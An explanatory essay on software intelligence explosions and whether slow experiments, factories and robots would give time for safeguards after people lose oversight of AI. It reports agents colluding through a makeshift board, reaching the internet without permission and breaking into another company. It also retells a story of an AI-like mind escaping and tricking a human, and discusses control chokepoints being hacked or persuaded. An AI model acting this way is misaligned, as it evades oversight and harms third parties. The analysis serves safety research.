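# Physical delays after a software intelligence explosion as time for safeguards

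## What is a software intelligence explosion, and why might its physical effects come later?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of AI progress in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI software, and each improvement makes them better at finding the next one. Software here covers algorithms, training data and code. The stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed, whereas today companies improve their software and buy more chips at the same time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, describes an intelligence explosion as a period in which years of advances arrive within months or less.

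During such a period, people might lose the ability to judge what the most capable systems are doing or why. Laboratories, factories, power supply and governments would probably speed up much less, at least at first. The systems would therefore need time to act on the physical world, which raises the question of whether safeguards could still prevent a catastrophe after human understanding has fallen behind.

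### Three feedback loops

AI can contribute to its own development through three feedback loops, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. In the software loop, AI systems write better training algorithms, produce better training data and find better ways to use a finished model. In the chip technology loop, they do the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots make more chips and do all the work this requires, from mining raw materials to building and running factories.

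| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | Chance that the loop alone would keep accelerating | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model; less for later refinements | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit new methods into factories and make new chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude, using energy captured on Earth |

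An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The last column measures growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Forethought calls the figures very rough, and the percentages don't account for human obstacles such as regulation or war. The software loop is the fastest of the three but the least certain to sustain itself.

A software intelligence explosion would probably also start before one driven by chip research or chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, AI companies can record their own staff doing it, and a test usually shows quickly whether a change helped. Chip research depends more on experiments with real materials and on knowledge that specialists outside the AI companies pass on in person. Chip production needs capable robots across a long supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

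### Could the software loop run away?

Much of the software loop already runs with little human labour. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision also rose, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

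Full automation would be a much bigger step. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. On one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

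A huge workforce does not guarantee an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. The standard measure of this balance is the returns to research effort, or r. Each time total research effort doubles, software quality doubles r times. If r is above 1, better software supports enough extra automated research that each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r equals 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If r is below 1, automation still gives an initial boost, but the feedback fades.

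The mathematics is short. Let A stand for software quality and E for research labour. Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists apply to innovation generally:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises whenever λ exceeds β, that is, whenever r = λ/β exceeds 1.

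Ho and Whitfill estimated r in 2025 for the research group Epoch AI, using the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the fields, Chan and colleagues get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of efficiency gains in training, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

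That calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that r stays constant, and that neither chips nor data run short, so it is not a forecast. The central values also have wide ranges around them. Only the 90% credible interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above 1; the intervals for the other two fields reach down to 0.73 and 0.38. Ho and Whitfill used counts of published papers as a proxy for research effort, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew rapidly over the period they studied, so some gains that look like better software may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimates of r too high. Other omissions, such as improvements made after a model's main training run, bias the estimates downward.

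Tom Davidson makes a more modest guess in his March 2025 model, which 80,000 Hours summarises in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. He thinks three years of progress in one year is most likely, and as many as ten is possible.

Recent data suggests that the acceleration may have begun. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw language model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. But a pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and may have applied two years of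 ordinary human research all at once. The loss curve alone cannot show whether the cause was this backlog or a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Chan and colleagues, writing two months before the data came out, judged that productivity gains from automation had not yet crossed the threshold for an explosion but were probably getting close. A METR (2026) note on the economics of an explosion reviews the possible bottlenecks, finds overwhelming evidence for none of them, and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

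### The unresolved compute objection

The most serious of those bottlenecks is compute, the computing power available for research. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, so if the number of automated researchers multiplies while the number of chips stays fixed, most of the new researchers might be unable to run experiments.

Whether that stops the explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using 27 yearly observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies shift between researchers and compute when the relative prices change. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute with better ideas and more careful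 experiments, but if it is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute can speed up progress only up to a limit.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on what they counted. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, and an explosion looked possible. When they counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that more researchers would add nothing without more large experiments. In that case, the software loop could explode only if better software made ideas so much easier to find that human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

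More efficient algorithms do not remove the compute constraint on experiments, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs and increase the size of frontier models in equal proportion. Being able to predict from small experiments what will work at large scale would help. Researchers can already do this for some things, but not for everything. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses algorithms whose advantages appear only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. An automated researcher with little compute might test the next such algorithm at small scale and discard it.

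The data are weak evidence for either side. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if the ratio has changed much, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Ho and Whitfill work through a case in which compute limits progress without capping it. Because compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, they divide every estimate of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. Even if compute does cap progress, the cap could be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows that with a fairly mild dependence on compute (an elasticity of about 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold before hitting the limit, which would be too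 fast for human overseers to keep up.

Even without a shortage of chips, each cycle of AI systems building better ones takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capability can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time per cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero. That cannot happen if each cycle includes a training run of months, or even days, but growth could still be faster than exponential, with each new generation of systems improving on the last by a larger factor.

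### How physical change came to be a separate question

The mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, and human intelligence would soon be "left far behind". His argument covers how machines would be designed, but not how long they would take to build.

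Early models tended to skip that step too. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems do the research that doubles computer speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The model works only if new chips arrive as fast as the systems can think of them, and Ord notes practical limits on how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

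Later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), described how AI could go from roughly human to far superhuman ability (a "takeoff") in only days or weeks. According to 80,000 Hours, few people now find an overnight takeoff plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. Those who expect a fast takeoff today usually expect it to take 3 to 12 months. Others, especially economists, expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, with chips and robots mattering more than algorithms.

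In 2025 several writers began to treat cognitive and industrial growth as distinct stages. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion separately. An industrial explosion is rapid compound growth in physical production once machines can build and run more machines without human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that abundant AI labour would not speed up every field equally. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, while slow or expensive experiments would still delay drug development and high-energy physics. Human decisions and institutional schedules would also lag. In one of their thought experiments, a century of technological change arrives at its usual pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

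The three loops give a more specific reason to expect a lag. Physical work would come under AI control later than software research, since robots and data about factory work are harder to get. Each cycle of improvement would also take longer, because a software improvement can be put back to use almost at once, whereas a new chip factory takes years. Chan and colleagues add that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much at first, because they would still need experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval.

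None of these delays is fixed, though. Forethought's three authors describe a rapid scenario in which software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting systems then find ways to shorten the delays in chip design and construction. Fast physical growth would start before the software loop had visibly slowed. They also describe a gradual scenario, in which the software loop is too weak to produce runaway progress and AI becomes strongly superhuman only after a long industrial expansion. If the compute objection is right, people would have longer to prepare, but the robots and factories might already exist by the time they lost oversight.

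### The argument from physical delay

The hope that the lag could be useful rests on five premises:

1. AI systems' cognitive abilities grow so fast that people can no longer reliably judge what the most capable systems are doing or why.
2. To cause an irreversible catastrophe, those systems would need to carry out physical steps.
3. Those steps take a substantial time, even for systems far more capable than people.
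4. Safeguards can take effect within that time.
5. The safeguards still work against a system more capable than the people who designed them.

If all five hold, there is a usable window between the loss of oversight and the earliest point at which AI systems could cause irreversible catastrophe. Each can be disputed, though for different reasons.

Whether people lose oversight of AI is partly a matter of choice. Chan and colleagues expect automation to take away the opportunities and expertise people need to spot problems, and they note that recent systems have become harder to oversee. But Pachocki has proposed that AI companies set common limits on capability and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has caught up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss data and agreed that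 developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. If companies kept to such limits, people might never lose oversight.

The second premise is doubtful where existing technology would be enough. An attack on computer networks doesn't require new factories, and a virus copies itself. The premise looks stronger for plans that require AI systems to replace the human workers who keep their chips and power running.

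Forethought's rapid scenario directly challenges the third, as does AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, which argues that AI capable of cognitive work could soon do physical work too, because the machinery it would need is relatively simple to build. The delay may also be shorter because companies are already building robots and automating laboratories for commercial reasons, and an AI system would not have to wait for machines that are already in place when oversight fails.

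Chan and colleagues say that some safeguards, whether laws, institutions or physical defences, need years of preparation, so a society that waited for extremely advanced AI before starting on them would finish too late. In some fields, including biology, defences also depend more on slow physical work than attacks do.

The fifth premise is the hardest to test in advance, since nobody has a vastly superhuman system to test it on. Weaker systems have already given some cause for doubt. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that roughly 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to work on security tests in isolation from one another, had coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The first premise, if true, also makes the fifth harder to support, because the further AI systems surpass their overseers,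 the less anyone can infer from a safeguard that held against earlier systems.

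## How far can better reasoning replace slow experiments?

The argument that physical delays would allow time for safeguards depends on some steps staying slow even for systems far more capable than people. Experiments are the obvious candidates. Better reasoning doesn't make a cell culture grow faster, though it might reduce the number of cultures needed.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer and the University of Tartu models the number of experiments separately from the time each one takes. Luuk argues that intelligence can reduce the number of experiments but does little to shorten each one.

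### Choosing what to test

In Luuk's model, research is a search through a pool of hypotheses. The researcher picks one, tests it, learns whether it was right and picks another. Some share of the pool, r, is productive, meaning that a test would confirm something useful. Intelligence, written β, is the probability that the researcher goes straight to the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise the researcher picks at random, and a random pick is productive with probability r. The chance that any given test pays off is therefore:

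π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r

Every test takes the same time, no matter who chose it. A more intelligent researcher gains only by wasting fewer tests, so the speedup M is the ratio of the two success rates:

M = π(β_high) / π(β_low)

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a superintelligent researcher (β = 0.9) succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and an ordinary one (β = 0.1) with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The speedup is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8. If a test takes a month, the superintelligent researcher finds something useful every 1.1 months on average, and the ordinary one every 5.3 months.

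If half the hypotheses in the pool are productive, random picks often succeed, so the speedup is only about 1.7. As productive hypotheses become very rare, random picks seldom succeed, and the speedup approaches its maximum of 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1).

Nobody can do better than succeed on every test, so perfect choices can speed up a researcher by at most one divided by that researcher's success rate. Scientists whose experiments succeed one time in five could become at most five times faster. The specific ceiling of 9 comes from Luuk setting ordinary intelligence at 0.1. Setting it at 0.009 would give a ceiling of 100, and the model includes no measurement of where human scientists fall on the scale.

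### Six simulated searches

The formula treats the pool of hypotheses as fixed, but in real research one discovery makes others possible. Luuk therefore ran a simulation with 100 hypotheses, some of which an agent could test only after confirming others. The value of each discovery also depended on which others the agent had already made. In most scenarios he added useless hypotheses to the pool.

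The digital and physical scenarios also had ten chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that a plan cannot avoid and that someone else can delay or refuse, such as an approval by a second person. Luuk placed them at the steps on which the most later discoveries depended. Each chokepoint required 20 times the resources of an ordinary test in the digital scenario and 5 times in the physical one.

He ran every scenario 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence and measured how long the agent took to make all the gains available to it. The table gives the average times for three of the levels, in arbitrary units.

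| Scenario | Time per test | Useless hypotheses per real one | Ordinary (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | Perfect selector (β = 1) | Speedup, superintelligent over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 1 | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 1 | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 1 | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with chokepoints | 1 | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
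| Physical | 100 | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with chokepoints | 100 | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

In the first two scenarios the agent starts out knowing 70% of what there is to know, and in the other four only 10%.

Even a perfect selector needs 902 units in the physical domain, against 9.4 in the digital one. Most of that gap comes from Luuk's choice to make physical tests 100 times as slow. Agents confirmed around 9 to 12 hypotheses per run, so most of the perfect selector's time went to about nine tests run one after another. Nine such tests would take nine weeks at a week each, or four and a half years at six months each. The simulation shows what follows if the necessary tests are slow and have to run in sequence, but it doesn't establish that they are.

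In the first two rows, adding useless hypotheses raised the superintelligent agent's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary agent took more than four times as long. The superintelligent agent's own time rose only from 12.2 units to 13.1. A system can therefore be many times faster than people at a problem and still take years to solve it. Only the absolute time matters for the window between loss of oversight and the earliest possible catastrophe.

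Luuk poses a dilemma for anyone who expects superintelligence to transform the physical world within days. He argues that intelligence gives a large advantage only on hard problems with many false leads, and that in the physical world those problems tend to require slow tests. He makes an exception for purely digital goals, where trial and error can run at the speed of software. By "fast" he means anywhere from minutes to a couple of weeks, so a route he calls slow might still take only months.

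Chokepoints cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 to 2.8 in the digital domain and from 8.9 to 5.5 in the physical one. With digital chokepoints, the superintelligent agent took almost five times as long as before, and the ordinary agent 1.6 times as long. Luuk concludes that authorisation delays affect more intelligent agents disproportionately, because they waste so little time otherwise that the delays make up most of their total. This is true proportionally, but the delays added more time for the ordinary agent (56 units against 41 in the digital case), and the superintelligent agent still finished first. No agent in the simulation could get round a chokepoint by hacking it or persuading the person in charge, so the results don't show whether real authorisation would withstand such attempts.

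Luuk concludes that governments should restrict what AI systems control and know, rather than how intelligent they are. He writes an agent's real-world impact as IKC + KC + C, where I, K and C are scores between 0 and 1 for intelligence, knowledge and control. In this formula, control can do harm alone, but intelligence adds nothing without both knowledge and control. He intends the formula as a way to keep track of these factors, not as a measured law. The argument that slow tests would hold back an AI system does not apply if the system already has all the knowledge it needs and lacks only control.

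### Ways around the fixed test time

Everything else in the model depends on the assumption that each test takes a fixed amount of time. Luuk calls this the model's "strongest structural commitment", and a superior reasoner might get around this limit in several ways.

It might design more informative experiments. Each test in the simulation gives a yes or no about one hypothesis, but a real experiment can bear on many at once. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a formula for choosing the next experiment in an automated laboratory:

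score = expected usefulness + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

The weights η, λ and κ express how much the experimenter cares about each term. A system using this rule would sometimes skip the experiment most likely to succeed and run one that rules out more alternatives. Luuk's perfect selector never does this, because it always takes the largest immediate gain. He replies that richer experiments would save little, since the perfect selector already runs close to the minimum number of tests, but that minimum assumes a separate test for every confirmed hypothesis. If each experiment could settle three hypotheses, three experiments would replace nine.

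A better reasoner might also find faster tests. Luuk replies that any new method must first be checked against the old one, at the old one's speed. This check does delay research, but only once. Suppose a project needs nine tests that each take 100 units of time, and the first validates a method that cuts every later test to 10 units. The project then takes 180 units instead of 900. Luuk accepts that better instruments could have this effect and that his simulation leaves it out.

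When enough laboratories run tests in parallel, it matters less who picks the hypotheses. In the worked example, an ordinary researcher succeeds 19% of the time. If ten such researchers choose hypotheses independently and test them at the same time, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, close to the superintelligent researcher's 91%. Parallel testing does not help when scientists need one result before they can design the next test, and adding laboratories does not make any single test shorter. Luuk adds that an AI system would first have to get the resources and permissions for huge experiments.

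The last option is to replace the experiment with a computer simulation. This works best where scientists know the governing rules or have enough data to train a model. Even then, they have to check the simulation against reality. Simulation works badly for chaotic systems, in which tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until the forecast is useless.

### How much could a system learn from existing data?

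A system that could work out the answer from existing data would need no new experiment. The best-known argument that this is possible is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average person is about as clever as today's brightest, the stars flicker for six weeks in a pattern that carries one bit per second. People realise that the pattern is a picture, and by the time the next few pictures arrive, ten years apart, they have worked out much of the physics of the universe the pictures came from.

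Yudkowsky argues that human scientists learn far less from evidence than is theoretically possible. In theory, one bit of data can be expected to eliminate up to half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty well-chosen bits could single out one possibility among a million, and a short video contains far more than twenty. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

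At the end of the story, the people turn out to be in the position of an AI system, running inside a computer that belongs to slow and rather unintelligent aliens. They get internet access, read the aliens' physics papers, solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding and trick someone into mixing the ingredients for tiny self-assembling machines. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people inside.

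A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that scientific deduction requires observations that isolate one variable from the others. Two apples falling side by side accelerate at the same rate and do not visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them about ten billion times as hard. Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built balance, a 160-kilogram weight and an enclosure that kept out draughts to measure the attraction between two balls. More video of a falling apple wouldn't help much, because the two-thousandth frame adds almost no information to the first twenty.

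titotal also tested readers with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and then revealed that both were computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A superintelligence that deduced general relativity from them would have been deducing something that wasn't there.

Yudkowsky's case doesn't depend on the webcam example, which is its weakest part. A real AI system would start with the whole published record of science, just as the people in the story read the aliens' papers before they acted. titotal concedes that no real system would have so little data, and that an AI could derive the laws of physics from the same experiments far faster than people did. The remaining dispute is over whether past experiments happened to isolate the variables that a new technology depends on.

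In some fields, better reasoning could probably have led to discoveries sooner. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could put it to general use. In particle physics, by contrast, researchers have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would make much difference. Luuk makes a similar point with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012.

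The story also depends on the tiny machines working the first time anyone mixes the ingredients, and good theory alone does not guarantee that kind of engineering success.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests treating intelligence the way economists treat labour or capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a research project may gain little from more intelligence if something else is scarce. He lists five such limits:

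- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and machinery take time, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence.
- Some questions lack the data to answer them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict well.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out many shortcuts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on the energy that computation requires.

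Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, as AI systems find new experimental methods or build better instruments. For biology, he guesses that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year. Although the average pace would be similar in both cases, he expects a fixed delay at the start, while the first experiments run and people or machines build the first equipment, followed by a great deal of parallel work. If he is right, physical limits would protect people most in the first year or so and progressively less afterwards.

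Amodei's estimate also assumes a fairly modest superintelligence, consisting of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A software intelligence explosion could go well beyond that. But Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) predicts slower progress, arguing that human failings and legal constraints are harder to get around than Amodei thinks.

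Ord thinks no system could become so intelligent that it no longer needed experiments. Even an optimal reasoner, he writes, "would need to perform experiments to gain knowledge", and it might still find chaotic systems impossible to predict. He also warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue until it produced such a reasoner. It could stall much earlier because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Training data contains especially little about things that people rarely put into words, which would include much of the practical skill of laboratory work.

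Ord's point supports only part of the third premise. Some experiments would remain necessary, but he doesn't estimate how many or how long they would take.

### How long did the fastest vaccines take?

Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of one of the first COVID-19 vaccines on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genome became public, but the vaccine took another eleven months to reach authorisation. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The final trial, with about 30,000 participants, began on 27 July and produced its first results on 16 November. The US regulator authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December.

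Designing the vaccine took two days of those eleven months. Instant reasoning would have saved at most that much, although the design drew on many years of earlier research that AI might have shortened. Making doses, testing them on small groups and running the large trial took the rest of the time. Participants received two injections four weeks apart, and researchers then waited until enough of them had caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo.

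Amodei thinks regulators should have approved the vaccines in about two months, and he expects AI to bring the whole process for a drug down to about a year. Ordinary drugs take much longer. Luuk gives days to weeks for making a candidate molecule, weeks to months for toxicity tests, years for clinical trials and decades for long-term observation. Amodei thinks much of the reason trials are slow is that the drugs barely work, and only a huge study can detect a small benefit. If AI systems designed much better drugs, smaller and shorter trials would be enough. Better reasoning would then shorten the trials themselves, a possibility that Luuk's model rules out.

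None of these durations reliably indicates how long a dangerous project would take. Trials exist to show that a product is safe and effective, and someone who wants to cause harm doesn't have to show either. But defenders who need a new vaccine have to wait for at least some of that evidence.

### What automated laboratories have shortened

A self-driving laboratory links robots to software that chooses experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which the software keeps a record of current knowledge, selects the next experiments and turns them into instructions that the machines carry out. The results then inform the next choice.

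In one of the largest recent demonstrations, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, 2026). This technique produces proteins in a mixture of cell components instead of in living cells, and the many ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict. GPT-5 designed the mixtures and interpreted the results, while the robots dispensed the liquids and measured how much protein each mixture made. The system tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cost of a standard test protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

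GPT-5 took over designing experiments, analyzing data and proposing new hypotheses. The robots took over most of the handling, and tested 78 different mixtures on each plate, four times each. Neither shortened the reaction itself, so each plate still had to incubate for about 20 hours. People still prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the machines, and ordered new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, though most of the enzymes it suggested were not available to buy.

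People did much of the troubleshooting too. In the first round, results from identical mixtures on the same plate varied by more than 40%, and GPT-5 flagged the problem in its notes. Ginkgo's staff then tested and reformulated some stock solutions by hand, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. People also chose the scientific goal, according to Ginkgo's Reshma Shetty, quoted in R&D World.

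It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's reasoning. Before the fourth round, the team gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. They also improved the DNA and the cell extract used in the mixtures. Performance then jumped, and any of these changes could have contributed. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), it took three rounds and two months after these changes to set the new record. OpenAI adds that the result covers one protein in one system, and that experienced operators are still necessary.

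The experiments needed some time, but far less than the project took. If all the plates in a round had incubated together, six rounds of 20 hours would have added up to five days, but the project took six months. Nearly all of that time went on things other than incubation, such as supplies, machine capacity and changes to the procedure. More robots, fuller stockrooms and better troubleshooting could remove much of it. The COVID-19 trial was different because waiting was part of the test.

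*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* in which agents operated an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface by running a fine probe over it. Agents that answered questions about the subject well were not reliably competent at operating the microscope. The survey concludes that AI systems can automate parts of the research cycle within a particular set-up, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a general AI scientist that works unattended.

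Mistakes can also do more harm than in software. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. Even when an experiment runs flawlessly, its results can be misinterpreted. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory for inorganic materials, announced a series of new compounds, but other chemists disputed whether they were new. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* takes the episode as a warning that doing physical experiments does not remove the risk of misreading the results.

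The GPT-5 and microscope experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Today's models are much stronger and could probably do more of the troubleshooting and make fewer mistakes with instruments. The protein mixtures would still need 20 hours, unless someone found a faster way to tell the good ones from the bad.

### Estimating one technology at a time

Delays differ so much between vaccines and protein mixtures that a single figure for how much AI speeds up science is little help in judging any particular danger. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes this complaint about forecasts in general, arguing that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI systems might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AI systems would probably invent molecular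 nanotechnology, or spacecraft that approach the speed of light, within a year or two. Whether they could do so depends as much on how difficult those technologies are to build as on how capable the AI systems are.

The proposal has three steps. A researcher first picks a technology and defines it concretely, for example a space probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and send the copies onward. The researcher then states some assumptions about AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast they work and which actuators they have (anything through which an AI system acts on the physical world). Finally, the researcher estimates the time or resources those systems would need.

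Engineers have sometimes correctly worked out what a technology could do years before anyone built it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket first reached it. Arthur C. Clarke worked out how satellites could relay signals around the world about 19 years ahead. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful examples, and including failed attempts might make the method look worse. Damon Binder's work on how fast an economy with abundant robot labour could expand solar power is the only public study Epoch AI could name that combines this kind of engineering with explicit assumptions about AI.

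Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can model the ideas of a superintelligence, analysts can start with an easier case, such as a billion AI systems that each match the best human experts. If those systems could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

Finding a quick route to a dangerous technology puts an upper limit on the delay, but people who rely on the delay need to know its minimum. If human-level engineers fail to find a quick route, that does not prove that none exists. The best support for a minimum delay would come from steps that no known method can avoid. For each dangerous technology, an analyst could ask how many tests must wait for the result of an earlier one, and how short each test could be with the best instruments anyone can foresee. Luuk's simulation multiplies those two quantities, but uses invented values.

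## How quickly could factories, robots and power supply grow?

Even an AI system that needed no further experiments would depend on people to run factories, power stations and chip plants. To do without people, it would need many robots, factories that make more robots, and electricity for both. The time needed to build all this matters most for plans that require AI self-sufficiency, meaning that AI systems could keep their chips, power and factories running without people.

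Published estimates seem to differ widely. In one, manufacturers make a few million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. In two others, industrial output doubles about once a year. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about who works in the factories and the state of the economy at the start.

### What robots can do in late 2026

Each estimate starts from the point when AI can control robots well enough to do most manual work. Robots cannot do this yet, though they are improving quickly.

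*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. If that rate is per bracket, a robot would sort 25 brackets without a mistake only about 36% of the time. DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they took or how fast the line ran.

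Results on other tasks varied widely. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. An earlier model's success rates on these tasks were 0%, 29% and 0%.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

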